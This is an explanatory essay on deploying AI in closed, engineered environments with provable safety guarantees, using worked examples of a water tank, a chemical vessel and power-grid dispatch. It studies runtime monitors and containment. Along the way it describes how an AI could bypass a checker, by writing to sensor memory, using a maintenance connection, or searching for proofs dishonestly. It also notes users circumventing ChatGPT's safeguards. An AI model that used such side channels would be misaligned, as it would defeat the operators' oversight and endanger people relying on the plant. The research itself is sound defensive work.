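# Closed, engineered environments as a way to deploy AI with safety guarantees

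## What is a safety guarantee for an AI system, and why close its environment?

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of approaches in which developers deploy an AI system together with a checkable, quantitative claim about its safety. The claim might be that a controller will keep a reactor below a certain temperature, or that the yearly chance of a blackout will stay below an agreed limit. Engineers have long made such claims about bridges and aircraft. Making them about AI is harder, partly because nobody can tell what a trained neural network will do next by inspecting it, and partly because the places where people want to use AI are full of things that nobody has modeled mathematically. In response, some researchers propose using very capable AI only inside closed domains. These are physical systems, such as electricity grids, automated laboratories and factories, that engineers have built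 so that they know, measure and limit the relevant states, inputs and outputs. The researchers hope that a mathematical model of such a system can cover everything that matters to safety.

The usual alternative is testing. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), the paper that named the approach, notes that ChatGPT was evaluated for months before release and that users got round its safety precautions within a day. Even a good test record is reliable only while conditions stay the same. A driverless car that covers a million miles without trouble probably fails less than once in a million miles, but only on the same kind of roads. Even there, human drivers may start to drive more aggressively around such cars once they are used to them.

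### Three parts, all relative to a model

Dalrymple and colleagues build the guarantee from three parts. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification is a mathematical statement of which outcomes are acceptable, often with a limit on the probability of unacceptable ones. A verifier is a procedure that checks whether the system meets the specification according to the world model.

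In the formal version, a policy π is the AI's rule for choosing actions from what it has observed so far. The world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and observation. The specification φ assigns each pair (π, m) a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that nothing overflows this year. The verifier computes or bounds φ(π, m), and the system qualifies if the result falls in a permissible range. Ideally, society should have set that range beforehand through deliberation.

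Modellers often cannot put a probability on what a human operator will do. Because m returns a set of distributions rather than a single one, they can instead list every behaviour they consider possible, and the verifier then has to check the specification against each one. Under the definition, the model should also include every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, over-approximate it. A sound over-approximation allows every behaviour the real system can show, and possibly more, so its errors are always pessimistic and reduce performance but not safety.

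Since φ takes m as an argument, the guarantee is always relative to the world model. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, point out that a proof can tie a system only to a description of it, and that whether the description fits reality is a separate matter. Lee (2015), in *The Past, Present and Future of Cyber-Physical Systems*, says that any definitive statement about a system's stability or safety is arguably a statement about a model. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each time step, a policy proven safe in the model will be safe in reality over n steps with probability at least (1−ε)ⁿ. If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong in any given minute, the guaranteed probability of safety over a year of 525,600 minutes is about 59%, even if the proof is flawless.

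So the model has to be adequate. Either modellers can add detail to it until it captures the environment as it is, or engineers can change the environment until a simple model describes it accurately.

Dalrymple and colleagues mostly discuss the first way. They rank world models from level 0 (no model) through learned black-box simulators (level 1) and causal models that human experts have fully audited (level 3) to models that someone has formally verified as sound abstractions of physical law (level 4). Level 5 uses no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world. They note that engineers have written adequate models by hand where the operating environment is "known or controllable", as for aircraft controllers. They doubt that hand-written models will be adequate for systems that deal directly with human users, the world economy or sensitive ecosystems, and turn to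 machine learning for those. They answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by saying that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, which a model only makes explicit. Both replies seem right, but neither produces a strong guarantee, because a model that accurately represents a very uncertain environment may yield only a weak bound.

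The second way is ordinary engineering practice. Lee observes that an engineer's model is a specification the physical system must match, whereas a scientific model should match the thing it describes. His best example is the computer chip. Its silicon is noisy and full of defects, yet manufacturers build it so that it follows a clean logical model billions of times a second for years.

### A tank that cannot overflow

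A water tank illustrates how the two ways differ. The tank overflows at 10 m, and an AI controls the inflow, which raises the level by at most 0.3 m a minute. A gauge checks the level once a minute. If it reads 9.5 m or more, an automatic drain opens until the next check and removes 0.5 m of water a minute; otherwise the drain stays shut. The model assumes that the gauge is accurate, that the drain responds at once and that nothing else adds water.

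Claim: if the level starts at or below 9.8 m, it never passes 9.8 m.

Suppose that the level at some check is at most 9.8 m. There are two cases.

1. The level is below 9.5 m. The drain is shut, and the level rises by at most 0.3 m before the next check, so it stays below 9.5 + 0.3 = 9.8 m.
2. The level is between 9.5 and 9.8 m. The drain is open, and the level changes by at most 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 m a minute. It falls throughout the minute.

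Either way, the level stays at or below 9.8 m for the whole minute, including at the next check. The same argument then applies to the next minute, so by induction the level never exceeds 9.8 m.

The pump's rate must stay within 0.3 m per minute at every moment. If the pump could deliver a minute's water all at once, a tank at 9.79 m would reach 10.09 m before the drain could take effect. The design does tolerate some gauge error, since with a gauge that reads up to 0.15 m low, the level would peak at 9.95 m. The statement "the level is at most 9.8 m" is a simple certificate, a mathematical object that shows a claim to be true and is easier to check than to find. The drain is a crude version of the backup controllers that larger systems use.

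This proof represents the AI only as a number between 0 and 0.3, regardless of its goals, training or intelligence. *AI and World Models* (2026) argues that any viable safety case must take this form, resting on the whole system so that one can say "It does not matter what the neural net does, as long as" some condition holds. The difficult part of such a safety case is establishing that condition.

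The induction matters too. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) warns that checking actions one at a time can prevent an immediate disaster but still let the system drift into a later one, through a series of individually acceptable actions and events outside anyone's control. If the tank had no drain and rain added 0.1 m a minute, a checker that looked only one minute ahead would let the AI pump at full rate from 9.55 m, because the level would only reach 9.95 m. The tank would overflow a minute later, even if the AI stopped pumping. The claim about 9.8 m avoids this problem because if it holds at the start of a minute, it still holds at the end.

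Suppose a second pipe, missing from the model, adds 0.4 m a minute. Total inflow can then reach 0.7 m a minute, and the argument fails in both cases. With the drain shut, water starting just under 9.5 m reaches the rim in about 43 seconds, before the next check. With the drain open, the level still climbs by 0.2 m a minute. The reasoning was valid, but its premise about inflow was false.

Enriching the model means adding the second pipe to the equations and redesigning the tank to handle it. A drain that removes 0.9 m a minute and opens at 9 m would keep the level below 9.7 m. But this repair requires an upper bound on the second pipe's inflow, which is hard to establish if the pipe carries storm water off a roof, and it doesn't protect against a third pipe. Changing the environment means welding a cap on the second pipe. Inflow returns to 0.3 m a minute, so the original premise is true again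 and the original proof applies unchanged, but somebody has to make sure the cap stays on.

### Three kinds of closure

"Closed" can mean several things, and a facility may have one kind of closure without the others.

Physical closure, such as the cap on the pipe, limits what can enter the environment, including water, heat, raw materials, people and animals. Controls on the AI can't limit these inputs, since the second pipe would flood the tank even with the AI switched off.

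Informational closure limits which signals can pass in and out. A stranger who can send commands to the drain valve, or false readings from the gauge, can invalidate the tank proof without adding any water. So can an AI that can write to the gauge's memory. Ciliberto and colleagues analyze this problem for software agents that must supply a proof before each action. If an agent has another channel to the system, the model must cover everything the agent might do through it, which may be so much that no action is ever provably safe. The classical remedy is to restrict the agent's access instead of modelling it. Ciliberto and colleagues assume strict isolation: the agent influences the protected system only through requests that the checker has accepted, each request's input is fixed when the request starts, and nothing else the agent computes or writes affects the system. Under that assumption,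 engineers can make one argument about the tools and their surroundings that holds for every agent, including hostile ones. They add that isolation is sufficient but not necessary, since an agent may keep direct access to something if the model already covers all the harm it could do there.

Causal closure limits what the system can affect outside. The tank's drain empties half a metre of water a minute onto whatever lies below, and a proof about the level in the tank doesn't rule out flooding a cellar. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) gives a software version. It treats the AI as a source of arbitrary actions and proves that the program around it lets only permitted effects out. The theorem needs a premise called effect exclusivity, which means that every externally visible effect passes through the one interface that was modelled. The theorem doesn't cover bugs in the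 operating system or the hardware, which the paper leaves to other defences. Like the tank's premise, which came from the welder, effect exclusivity therefore has to come from how people build and inspect the machine.

This also separates closed domains from the older idea of "boxing" a powerful AI, which relies only on narrow channels. In guaranteed safe AI, as Dalrymple and colleagues describe it, the AI's output must be verified before it is used. A closed domain uses both verification and narrow channels, and the channels are meant to keep the verifier's model accurate.

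### Which domains qualify

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, set up a programme to demonstrate the approach. The programme's founding thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), lists criteria for a good early application.

The domain should be "known in principle", meaning that scientists broadly agree on how it works and can measure it in enough detail, so the difficulty is mostly the number of components. It should be "predictable in principle", so that small errors about the starting state do not ruin the forecast. It should also be scalable, with the same problem available at many sizes, from an almost trivial instance, through ones that existing methods handle routinely, to one that would be "a game-changer" if anyone could solve it. Some baseline predictor or controller, however rough or resource-intensive, should already be running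 the large instances, so that the new system can be compared with it and has a standard to beat. The remaining criteria are a need for trust that currently keeps AI out, benefits of hundreds of millions of pounds a year, and either no systematic bias in the data or a plan to deal with it.

The tank passes the first two easily and fails on value. Electricity dispatch looks good on nearly all of them. None of the criteria, however, requires a domain to be closed. Dalrymple's list of candidates includes epidemiology, robots in human environments and weather prediction, and the last sits oddly with the criterion about starting conditions. The criteria pick out places where a good model is likely to exist. Closure is one way to make a place like that, and probably the more dependable one where people would otherwise wander through. (The programme has since moved its initial focus to cybersecurity,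 according to the thesis's second version, Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*.)

### Why not verify any program at all?

Even if verification works for a tank, it cannot fully succeed for programs in general. This limits the alternative of leaving the environment open, letting the AI write any software it likes, and having a gatekeeper check each program before it runs. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) proves how such checking fails.

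The theorem rests on three assumptions. Programs are written in a language that can express any computation, with no fixed bound on time or memory. Whether a program satisfies the rule depends on its visible behaviour, not on its text. Every verdict needs finite evidence that a machine can check in finite time. Pérez-Acle considers three rules: never perform a forbidden action, never let the output depend on a secret, and eventually answer every request. He asks whether two rulebooks, one certifying the permitted programs and the other the forbidden ones, could together cover every program.

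No rulebook can certify every safe program, whether the guarantee concerns a forbidden action, secrecy or answering requests. Consider a program that first runs some other computation and takes the forbidden action only if that computation finishes. The program is safe exactly when the computation runs forever. Turing showed that no procedure can predict, for every computation, whether it will stop, so no rulebook can certify all the safe programs of this form. For example, a program might search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and misbehave if it finds one. Certifying that program would require proving Goldbach's conjecture. Watching a program for long enough will expose any forbidden action it takes, but for secrecy and answering requests, no rulebook can identify all the violations either.

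A time limit makes every question decidable, since only the first T steps count, but not necessarily quick to answer. Pérez-Acle shows that an always-correct checker must take roughly T steps on some program. One such program runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicted.

The theorem rules out a single method that settles every program, but people can still prove "never" about a particular system, as the tank proof does. Hard cases are also rare among random programs. In a simulation of 2.2 million random programs, about 1.6% were unsafe, and a 128-step test caught all of those. This offers limited reassurance when a very capable AI writes the program, because the hard cases are the ones someone constructs to defeat the checker.

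Restriction makes complete answers possible. Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper can admit and refuse programs correctly if there is a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and none that it must refuse. The list may omit any number of safe programs that nobody needs. For a simple enough class, such as programs that load a number and return it, the gatekeeper can check membership by reading the program's text. A closed domain can restrict the AI further, so that it submits no programs and only picks an inflow between 0 and 0.3.

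Even a finite system can take too long to check. A machine with m bits of memory has 2ᵐ states, and Pérez-Acle shows that an always-correct checker needs on the order of 2ᵐ steps in the worst case. The tank has infinitely many possible levels, but a two-line proof is enough because two cases cover all of them. A larger facility needs some comparable regularity, and its engineers may have to design for that as well as for enclosure.

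## How would a capable AI be put to work inside a closed domain?

A capable AI could either design the controller for a closed domain or be the controller. Dalrymple's plan for ARIA relies mostly on AI as the designer. It starts from a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Copies of this model help write the world model and search for proofs. Another copy becomes the controller after engineers have, for example, pruned it or trained a smaller network to imitate it. Only that controller runs the plant, and a gatekeeper, made up of the world model, specification and verifier, determines whether it may.

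### From model to deployment

1. AI and human experts write the world model and the specification. One copy of the frontier model interviews scientists, another extracts equations from papers, another fits measurements, and each proposes changes to a shared mathematical model. A further copy helps the people affected to discuss risks and benefits and turns their conclusions into numerical limits. These are drafts, and nobody has to trust them.
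2. Humans audit both. They review every proposed change, much as programmers review each other's code. From here on everyone treats the model as the truth about the plant, so everyone is relying on the auditors. People must therefore be able to read the modelling language, which must also be precise enough for proofs.
3. AI trains a controller. Nobody has to trust this either. When the verifier finds a situation in which the controller would break the specification, that situation goes into the next round of training.
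4. AI searches for a certificate. The searcher can be opaque or even dishonest. If the checker is sound, the worst outcome is that no valid certificate turns up.
5. A small checker accepts or rejects the certificate. Everyone has to trust this program, and Dalrymple wants it to be simple enough for people to understand and verify by hand.
6. Operators deploy the controller that passed, and no other. They are trusting that the installed software computes exactly the function in the proof. Dalrymple lists a tool to assure this, but only as a stretch goal.

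Dalrymple allows the AI that searches for proofs and the AI that runs the plant to be "strongly superhuman", but keeps the AI that drafts the model at roughly human level. This is presumably because a checker will find any false step in a proof, while only human reviewers can check the model. If an AI leaves the second pipe out of the tank model, for example, it has made no logical error, and only an auditor who knows about the pipe can catch the omission.

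Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes in the 2026 revision of Dalrymple's thesis that as AI takes over the proving, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". Auditors then become the bottleneck, because AI can draft models much faster than people can read them. With this workflow, people inspect a model of the domain instead of a neural network. That is an improvement if a team of engineers can read the model, which is more likely for a plant they designed than for a city.

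### What counts as harm

Dalrymple gives the example of a specification that requires the AI to have less than a one in ten thousand chance of harming somebody who would have been fine had it done nothing.

This computation covers each way ω that everything uncertain could turn out, including the weather, the demand and which parts break. For each ω, it runs the world model twice, once with the AI controller in charge and once with a controller that does nothing. An ω is bad if at least one person comes to harm in the first run but not in the second. The specification holds if the bad ω have a total probability below 10⁻⁴.

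Suppose people come to harm under AI control in 30 cases out of 100,000, and in 25 of those every victim would have come to harm anyway. Only the other five count, so the probability is 5 × 10⁻⁵ and the controller passes, although the overall rate of harm is three times the limit.

The rule does not offset harms with benefits. If the AI prevents fifty injuries and causes one to somebody else, that ω is still bad. An AI that never acts always passes, however much harm it could have prevented.

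Engineers also need to choose the baseline carefully. If the baseline is "do nothing" and a reactor explodes whenever nobody controls it, everyone nearby comes to harm in the second run for every ω. An AI that blew up the reactor would then pass, because it would harm nobody who would otherwise have been fine. Such plants would need a different baseline, such as the existing controller. An auditor could easily miss this, since the formula looks the same in both cases.

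Finally, a limit of 10⁻⁴ means little without a time period, because 10⁻⁴ per hour allows far more risk than 10⁻⁴ per decade.

### A certificate for a random system

When the model includes chance, the certificate can be a function V that assigns a number to each state of the plant. V must never be negative, and it must be at least 1 on every unsafe state. From any safe state, the average value of V one step later must be no higher than its current value. Mathematicians call a quantity with this last property a supermartingale. If engineers find such a V, the chance that a plant starting in state x₀ ever reaches an unsafe state is at most V(x₀).

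Suppose we freeze the plant the moment it enters an unsafe state. V does not rise on average before the freeze and does not change after it, so its average after N steps is at most V(x₀). V is also at least 1 in every run that has frozen and at least 0 in all the others, so its average is at least the probability that the plant has frozen by step N. That probability is therefore at most V(x₀). This is true for every N, so the probability that the plant ever enters an unsafe state is also at most V(x₀).

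For example, the contents of a chemical vessel spoil at 29 degrees above their resting temperature. With the controller running, the temperature each second rises one degree with probability 1/3 or falls one degree with probability 2/3. Let V(k) = 2^(k−29), where k is the number of degrees above rest, so V is 1 when the contents spoil. From k degrees, the average next value is 1/3 × 2V(k) + 2/3 × ½V(k) = V(k), so V does not rise on average. A vessel that starts at its resting temperature therefore seems to have only a 2⁻²⁹ chance of ever spoiling, about two in a billion.

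This is wrong, because the temperature cannot fall below rest. At k = 0 the vessel either warms by a degree or stays where it is, so the average of V rises by a third of 2⁻²⁹, or about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. The third condition therefore fails by a tiny amount, and no other V would make the claim true. A vessel that receives random kicks forever will eventually receive 29 upward ones in a row, so it is certain to spoil. Most real plants also operate in a bounded region where the noise never dies away. For such systems, *Verification and Control for Finite-Time Safety of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Functions* (2019) shows that no supermartingale exists except a constant V, which proves nothing.

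The usual fix is to let V rise on average by at most a small amount c per step, which gives a weaker guarantee. After N steps the average of V is at most V(x₀) + cN, and by the same argument the chance of reaching an unsafe state within N steps is also at most V(x₀) + cN. *Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems* (2025) traces the method back to 1967 and describes it as widely used.

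For the vessel, c = 10⁻⁹ is enough. A day's operation (86,400 seconds) adds about 0.00009 to the bound, and a year's adds about 0.03. After about 32 years the bound exceeds 1 and is useless. Under a limit of 10⁻⁴, one certificate would cover the vessel for about 28 hours.

This is one reason to issue guarantees for short periods and renew them. In a later version of his thesis, Dalrymple asks for controllers with "finite-horizon safety guarantees". Ammann explains in *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that if operators could not verify the controller again by the end of the period, the plant would shut down or move to a safe mode. She notes that a shorter period makes each verification easier but leaves less time to do the next one.

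Renewal on its own does not make the year any safer. In the vessel's case, 365 daily certificates at 0.00009 each still add up to about 0.03. Renewal does give operators a chance, between certificates, to measure the actual state, correct the model, replace worn parts, or refuse to renew. If they renew automatically, daily certificates add paperwork but provide no more safety than an annual one.

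### Checking each action

The vessel's certificate covers a fixed controller, approved before it starts work. This approach doesn't suit an AI that is too large to analyze or that keeps learning while it works. The alternative is to leave the AI itself unverified and check that each of its actions leaves a way to return to safety.

Control engineers have long used the Simplex architecture, in which an unverified advanced controller runs the system and a decision module hands control to a backup controller when the system nears an unsafe state. The original design requires engineers to prove the backup controller safe in advance, which is hard for complicated systems. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi et al., 2021) removes that requirement. Its decision module verifies each backup plan while the system is running and needs no information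 about how either controller works internally.

At every step, the AI proposes an action, and the backup controller extends it into a plan that ends in a state the system can stay in indefinitely. The decision module uses the world model to check whether the whole plan keeps the system within its limits under every disturbance the model allows. If it does, the module replaces the stored plan with the new one. If it doesn't, or if the check takes too long, the module keeps the old plan. Either way, the system carries out the next command in the stored plan.

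The safety proof is an induction, like the one for the tank. Suppose the stored plan is safe from the current state onwards. The module replaces it only with another plan that is safe from that state, and after the system carries out one command, the rest of the plan is safe from the new state. So if the system starts with a safe plan, it always has one. The proof holds even if the AI and the backup controller are both wrong or hostile.

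The tank in the earlier example overflows at 10 m. Its pump adds up to 0.3 m a minute and rain adds up to 0.1 m. This time the decision module also operates the drain, which removes 0.5 m a minute. At 9.55 m, the AI proposes pumping at full rate. The backup plan is to pump for one minute with the drain shut, then stop the pump and open the drain. Under this plan the level would peak at no more than 9.95 m and then fall, so the module accepts the proposal. A minute later, the AI proposes another minute of pumping at full rate. The level could now reach 10.35 m, so the module rejects the proposal and continues with the stored plan, which stops the pump and opens the drain. After another minute, the level is back at 9.55 m or lower.

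Without a drain, the module could not approve any plan, because nothing in the model stops the rain and so the induction would have no starting point.

Ammann says the check only needs to cover about two steps ahead. This is true if engineers have already worked out all the states from which the backup controller can recover, since the module then only has to check whether the next state is among them. Without that preparation, as in the design by Mehmood and colleagues, the module has to follow each plan to its end. Dalrymple's version is also weaker in one respect, because it only requires the backup controller to be "very likely" to recover. Small chances of failure then accumulate from step to step, as they do for the vessel.

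The induction can fail in practice, for example when the stored plan is invalid because the model is wrong. If the drain has jammed while the tank is at 9.95 m, the rain alone brings the water to the rim in 30 seconds.

In the published design, a late check is harmless because the module stops calculating and uses the stored plan. If the module instead waited for the answer while the last command stayed in force, the delay could be dangerous. With the water at 9.95 m and the pump still running, the tank would overflow in seven and a half seconds. People therefore have to trust the cut-off timer too. Mehmood and colleagues also suggest running the two unverified controllers on separate hardware, so that they cannot crash the computer that the module needs.

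The AI may also affect the plant without going through the module, for example through a maintenance connection to the pump. The proof covers only the commands the module issues, so it depends on the same effect exclusivity that Moon and Varshney assume for software agents.

Mehmood and colleagues tested the architecture in simulation on groups of F-16s, which neural networks steered across a circle towards each other. Two aircraft collided under the networks alone, but with the decision module in place, all fifteen crossed while staying 1,500 feet apart. They flew in a pattern that resembled a roundabout, which nobody had programmed.

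Mehmood and colleagues point out that the safety theorem would also hold for a module that rejected every action the AI proposed. They prove separately that the AI keeps full control if its actions always leave a way back to safety, the backup controller always finds a safe plan when there is one, and the module always recognizes that plan as safe. Real components will fall short of these conditions, and each shortfall will lead the module to overrule the AI when it was right. The method works best where a permanently safe condition is easy to reach. A car can pull over and a drone can land, but an electricity grid can't simply shut down, because a blackout is one of the harms to avoid.

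### What verifiers can handle in 2026

How much of this works today depends on whether engineers want to verify the controller itself or only its actions. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) reviews the tools for verifying the controller. Neural controllers are usually produced by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward.

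The mature tools check whether any input in a given range could lead a network to choose a forbidden action in a single decision. They work on small feedforward networks, in which signals pass straight from input to output and nothing carries over from one decision to the next. The survey's benchmarks use networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, for two simple computer-game tasks (balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft), and for bringing an aircraft back into formation. Even for these small networks, the computation needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the size of the network.

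Finding all the inputs that lead to a forbidden action is harder still. For one collision-avoidance network, an exact method took about an hour and three quarters. An approximate method took 13 seconds and found 91% of the dangerous input region. The approximate result is useful for debugging, but a guarantee must also cover the other 9%.

A closed domain needs safety over time, and the tools for verifying that are much less advanced. Marzari and colleagues report that the field has no standard benchmarks for verification over many steps, and that the number of situations to consider quickly becomes unmanageable. They list controllers with memory, teams of controllers, and transformers (the type of network behind today's large language models) as open problems. So nobody can currently prove in advance that a frontier model connected to a plant will behave safely.

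Certificates such as V are the most promising way to reason about many steps at once, and researchers now train neural networks to serve as V when nobody can write one by hand. In the revised thesis, Ammann doubts that anyone could find an ordinary written-out proof for a neural network that runs a power grid, and hopes to use learned certificates instead. But a learned V is harder to check than the one for the vessel, where one line of algebra covered every temperature above rest. A program has to divide the space of possible states into boxes and bound the average change in V for each box. With 100 slices per dimension, a state described by five numbers needs 10¹⁰ boxes, and one described by ten needs 10²⁰. Practical tools cut finely only where they must, which reduces the number of boxes but doesn't stop it from growing with each added dimension.

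*Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) describes a method that trains controllers and certificates together for systems with random noise. It outperforms the previous best method but only goes up to five dimensions. Its experiments require a 95% chance of reaching a target while avoiding danger, so up to one run in twenty may fail. Some of those runs would only fail to reach the target, but this is still far from one failure in ten thousand. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) verifies six systems and reports much faster checking on graphics processors, but still describes large networked systems as a fundamental challenge. According to *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026), most methods of this kind also assume complete knowledge of how the system behaves. A closed domain is meant to supply that knowledge, so this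 limitation matters less here than on a public road.

A commenter on Ammann's post who attended the workshop where researchers drafted the original proposal calls it "vaporware" and asks for a demonstration project. So far, published results demonstrate the approach only on small systems.

Two uses of a very capable AI look feasible now. It can design a small controller that existing tools can verify, or it can run the plant itself with a decision module checking every action. The second use works with an AI of any size, because the module checks only the AI's actions. The size of the plant still matters, because the module has to predict the plant's behaviour faster than real time. Repetition in the plant's design can reduce the work. *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (Zhou, Wu and Yang, 2026) gives each unit in a group of robots or a line of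 vehicles a certificate that depends only on its neighbours, and reuses controllers and certificates wherever the same arrangement of units recurs.

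## Can an AI run an electricity grid within proven limits?

Electricity dispatch meets nearly all of Dalrymple's criteria for a first application. It also has a safety rule, N-1 security, that engineers wrote down long before anyone considered using AI for dispatch. The rule requires a grid to stay within its limits after the loss of any single line, generator or other element.

Dispatch means deciding how much each power station produces. It is difficult because operators can't choose the route that power takes. Once the stations' output and the customers' demand are fixed, physics determines the voltage at every bus (a junction where lines, generators or customers connect) and the flow on every line. Engineers call the calculation of these voltages and flows a power flow.

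### A grid with three buses

Suppose three lines join three buses in a triangle. Customers at bus 3 need 90 MW. Power from a generator at bus 1 costs £20 per MWh, and power from one at bus 2 costs £50. The lines have equal reactance, a measure of how strongly they oppose alternating current. Line 1-2 can carry 50 MW and the other two can carry 100 MW each.

The cheapest dispatch takes all 90 MW from bus 1 and costs £1,800 an hour. The power reaches bus 3 by two paths, directly and through bus 2. The path through bus 2 has twice the reactance, so it carries half as much power, 30 MW compared with 60 MW on the direct line. Every line is within its limit.

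If line 1-3 fails, all 90 MW must flow through bus 2, but line 1-2 can carry only 50 MW. The line's protection would disconnect it, and bus 3 would lose power. For the grid to be N-1 secure, bus 1 can therefore produce at most 50 MW, and bus 2 must supply the other 40 MW. This costs £1,000 + £2,000 = £3,000 an hour.

The new dispatch also survives the other failures. If line 2-3 fails, bus 2's 40 MW flows through line 1-2 to bus 1, and line 1-3 carries the full 90 MW. If line 1-2 fails, each generator uses its own line to bus 3. If a generator fails, the lines can carry 90 MW from the other generator, provided that generator has the spare capacity and can raise its output in time. Customers pay £1,200 an hour for this security, though nothing fails in almost all of those hours.

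In general, operators solve a problem called security-constrained optimal power flow. They choose outputs gᵢ, with prices cᵢ, to minimise the total cost Σ cᵢgᵢ, subject to these conditions for every k = 0, 1, …, K:

- power balances at every bus of grid k, according to the power flow equations;
- the flow on every line is within that line's limit;
- the voltage at every bus is between its minimum and maximum;
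- every generator is between its minimum and maximum output.

Grid 0 is the intact grid, and every other value of k is the grid with one element missing. For line failures in the three-bus grid, the problem reduces to minimising 20g₁ + 50g₂ with g₁ + g₂ = 90, g₁ ≤ 50 (in case line 1-3 fails) and g₂ ≤ 50 (in case line 2-3 fails). Any g₁ from 40 to 50 is secure, and g₁ = 50 is the cheapest.

Operators can sometimes use a cheaper dispatch by planning how to correct an overload. If line 1-2 could carry 90 MW for ten minutes before it overheated, and bus 2 could add 40 MW within those ten minutes, the £1,800 dispatch would be acceptable. But the guarantee would then depend on how fast people and machines respond, as well as on the power flows.

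A grid with 2,000 elements has 2,000 single failures to check and almost two million pairs of failures, which is one reason the N-1 rule covers only single failures.

### What a certified worst case means

The example leaves out voltage. The full problem, AC optimal power flow, includes it and is nonlinear, so conventional solvers are slow. Researchers have therefore trained neural networks to compute a dispatch directly from demand.

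Suppose such a network reads the demand at bus 3, which ranges from 54 to 90 MW, and outputs g₁, the generation at bus 1. The correct output is always 50 MW. In 5,000 tests, the output never exceeds 50.5 MW. If line 1-3 failed, line 1-2 would carry all of bus 1's generation, so the worst violation of its 50 MW limit found in testing is 0.5 MW. A verifier then proves that the output is between 47 and 53 MW for every demand in the range. This certifies that no violation exceeds 3 MW, so the true worst case is between 0.5 and 3 MW.

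If the operator subtracts 3 MW from every output, g₁ always falls between 44 and 50, and the dispatch survives any line failure at an extra cost of £90 an hour. Subtracting 0.5 MW would not guarantee this, because the next demand might produce a larger error than any in the tests.

In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) computed such bounds for benchmark grids of 57, 118, 300 and 793 buses. Their neural networks are small, with three hidden layers of 75 to 250 neurons each. They trained each one on 40,000 solved cases, with loads between 60% and 100% of nominal.

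One design outputs generator settings and leaves a conventional solver to calculate the resulting voltages and flows. It is 40 to 140 times faster than solving the full problem. Verification tools can bound the settings but not the voltages and flows that the solver calculates from them. The other design predicts the voltage at every bus, and a formula then gives the line flows. It is between about 6,800 and 60,000 times faster, and a verifier can check every limit.

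Earlier work, including some by the same group, used exact verification. Each neuron either passes its input on or outputs zero, so a verifier can represent it by a yes-or-no variable and use an optimiser to find the worst possible demand. But every added neuron can double the number of combinations, and the grid's equations make the search harder. Bound propagation is quicker because it only calculates upper and lower bounds for each layer of the network, covering the whole range of demands at once. It never underestimates the worst case, but the bounds loosen with each layer, so it can overestimate it.

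Giraud and colleagues use bound propagation during training, penalizing the network for its certified worst case as well as its errors on examples. Afterwards they run a slower verifier, which splits the problem into pieces and bounds each one until it reaches its time limit. For their networks that predict voltages, the table gives the largest violation of a voltage limit as a percentage of nominal voltage.

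| Grid | Ordinary training, certified | Worst-case training, certified | Worst-case training, found in 5,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 344 | 13 | 0 |
| 118 buses | 132 | 38 | 2 |
| 300 buses | 273 | 37 | 8 |
| 793 buses | 5,300 | 35 | 5 |

The 5,300% bound is very loose, since no grid could exceed its voltage limit by that much. The new training improves the bound greatly, but 35% is still far too high. On a 400 kV line it would be 140 kV beyond the limit, whereas Spain lets its 400 kV grid run only 35 kV above nominal. Giraud and colleagues concede that the bound may have to shrink further before widespread use. Their proofs are real, but most establish limits that no operator could accept. The clearest success is on the 57-bus grid, where they prove that no demand in the range leads the network to a state with an overloaded line.

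Even that proof covers only the voltages the network predicts, and the real grid may settle at different ones. The predicted voltages have to deliver the power that customers draw, but they do so only roughly. On the 793-bus grid, worst-case training raised the average error in active power at an individual load from about 10% to about 15%. Giraud and colleagues note that at a bus with no generator, nothing nearby can absorb the difference. Their optimisation problem also includes no failures, so proving N-1 security would mean repeating the work for every version of the grid with one element missing.

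Operators can easily remove some of the violations by capping a generator's setting, as they could cap g₁ at 50 in the three-bus grid. The certificate matters for voltages and line flows, which operators can't cap this way because each depends on many settings at once.

A narrower range of demand also helps. For the networks that output generator settings, nearly all the certified violations shrink to almost nothing as the range narrows to a single point. An operator could perhaps verify the network each hour against that hour's forecast, rather than once for the whole year. The networks that predict voltages benefit much less, because most of their slack comes from the grid's equations and the verifier's time limit.

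### Checking the moves of a learning agent

A decision module that checks each action avoids the need to analyze the neural network that proposed it. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tried a simple version in a grid simulator. A learned policy proposes either disconnecting a line or doing nothing. A "shield" simulates the proposal one step ahead and replaces it with doing nothing if any line would exceed 98% of its limit.

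Malik ran each controller 20 times on a 14-bus grid with a line forced out of service, for up to 200 steps per run. The plain learned policy lasted 50 steps on average, and line loading peaked at 121% of the limit. With the shield, it lasted 158 steps, but loading still peaked at 114%. A two-level policy with a shield lasted all 200 steps with a peak of 85%, and the shield intervened about once in four runs.

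Malik describes safety here as a runtime invariant, meaning that it holds at every step whatever the policy does. An average peak of 114% is incompatible with that. Like the tank without a drain, the shield checks only one step ahead, and nobody has shown that its fallback of doing nothing is safe. After a line fails, doing nothing may let the next line overload. The decision module of Mehmood and colleagues would have required a safe backup plan first.

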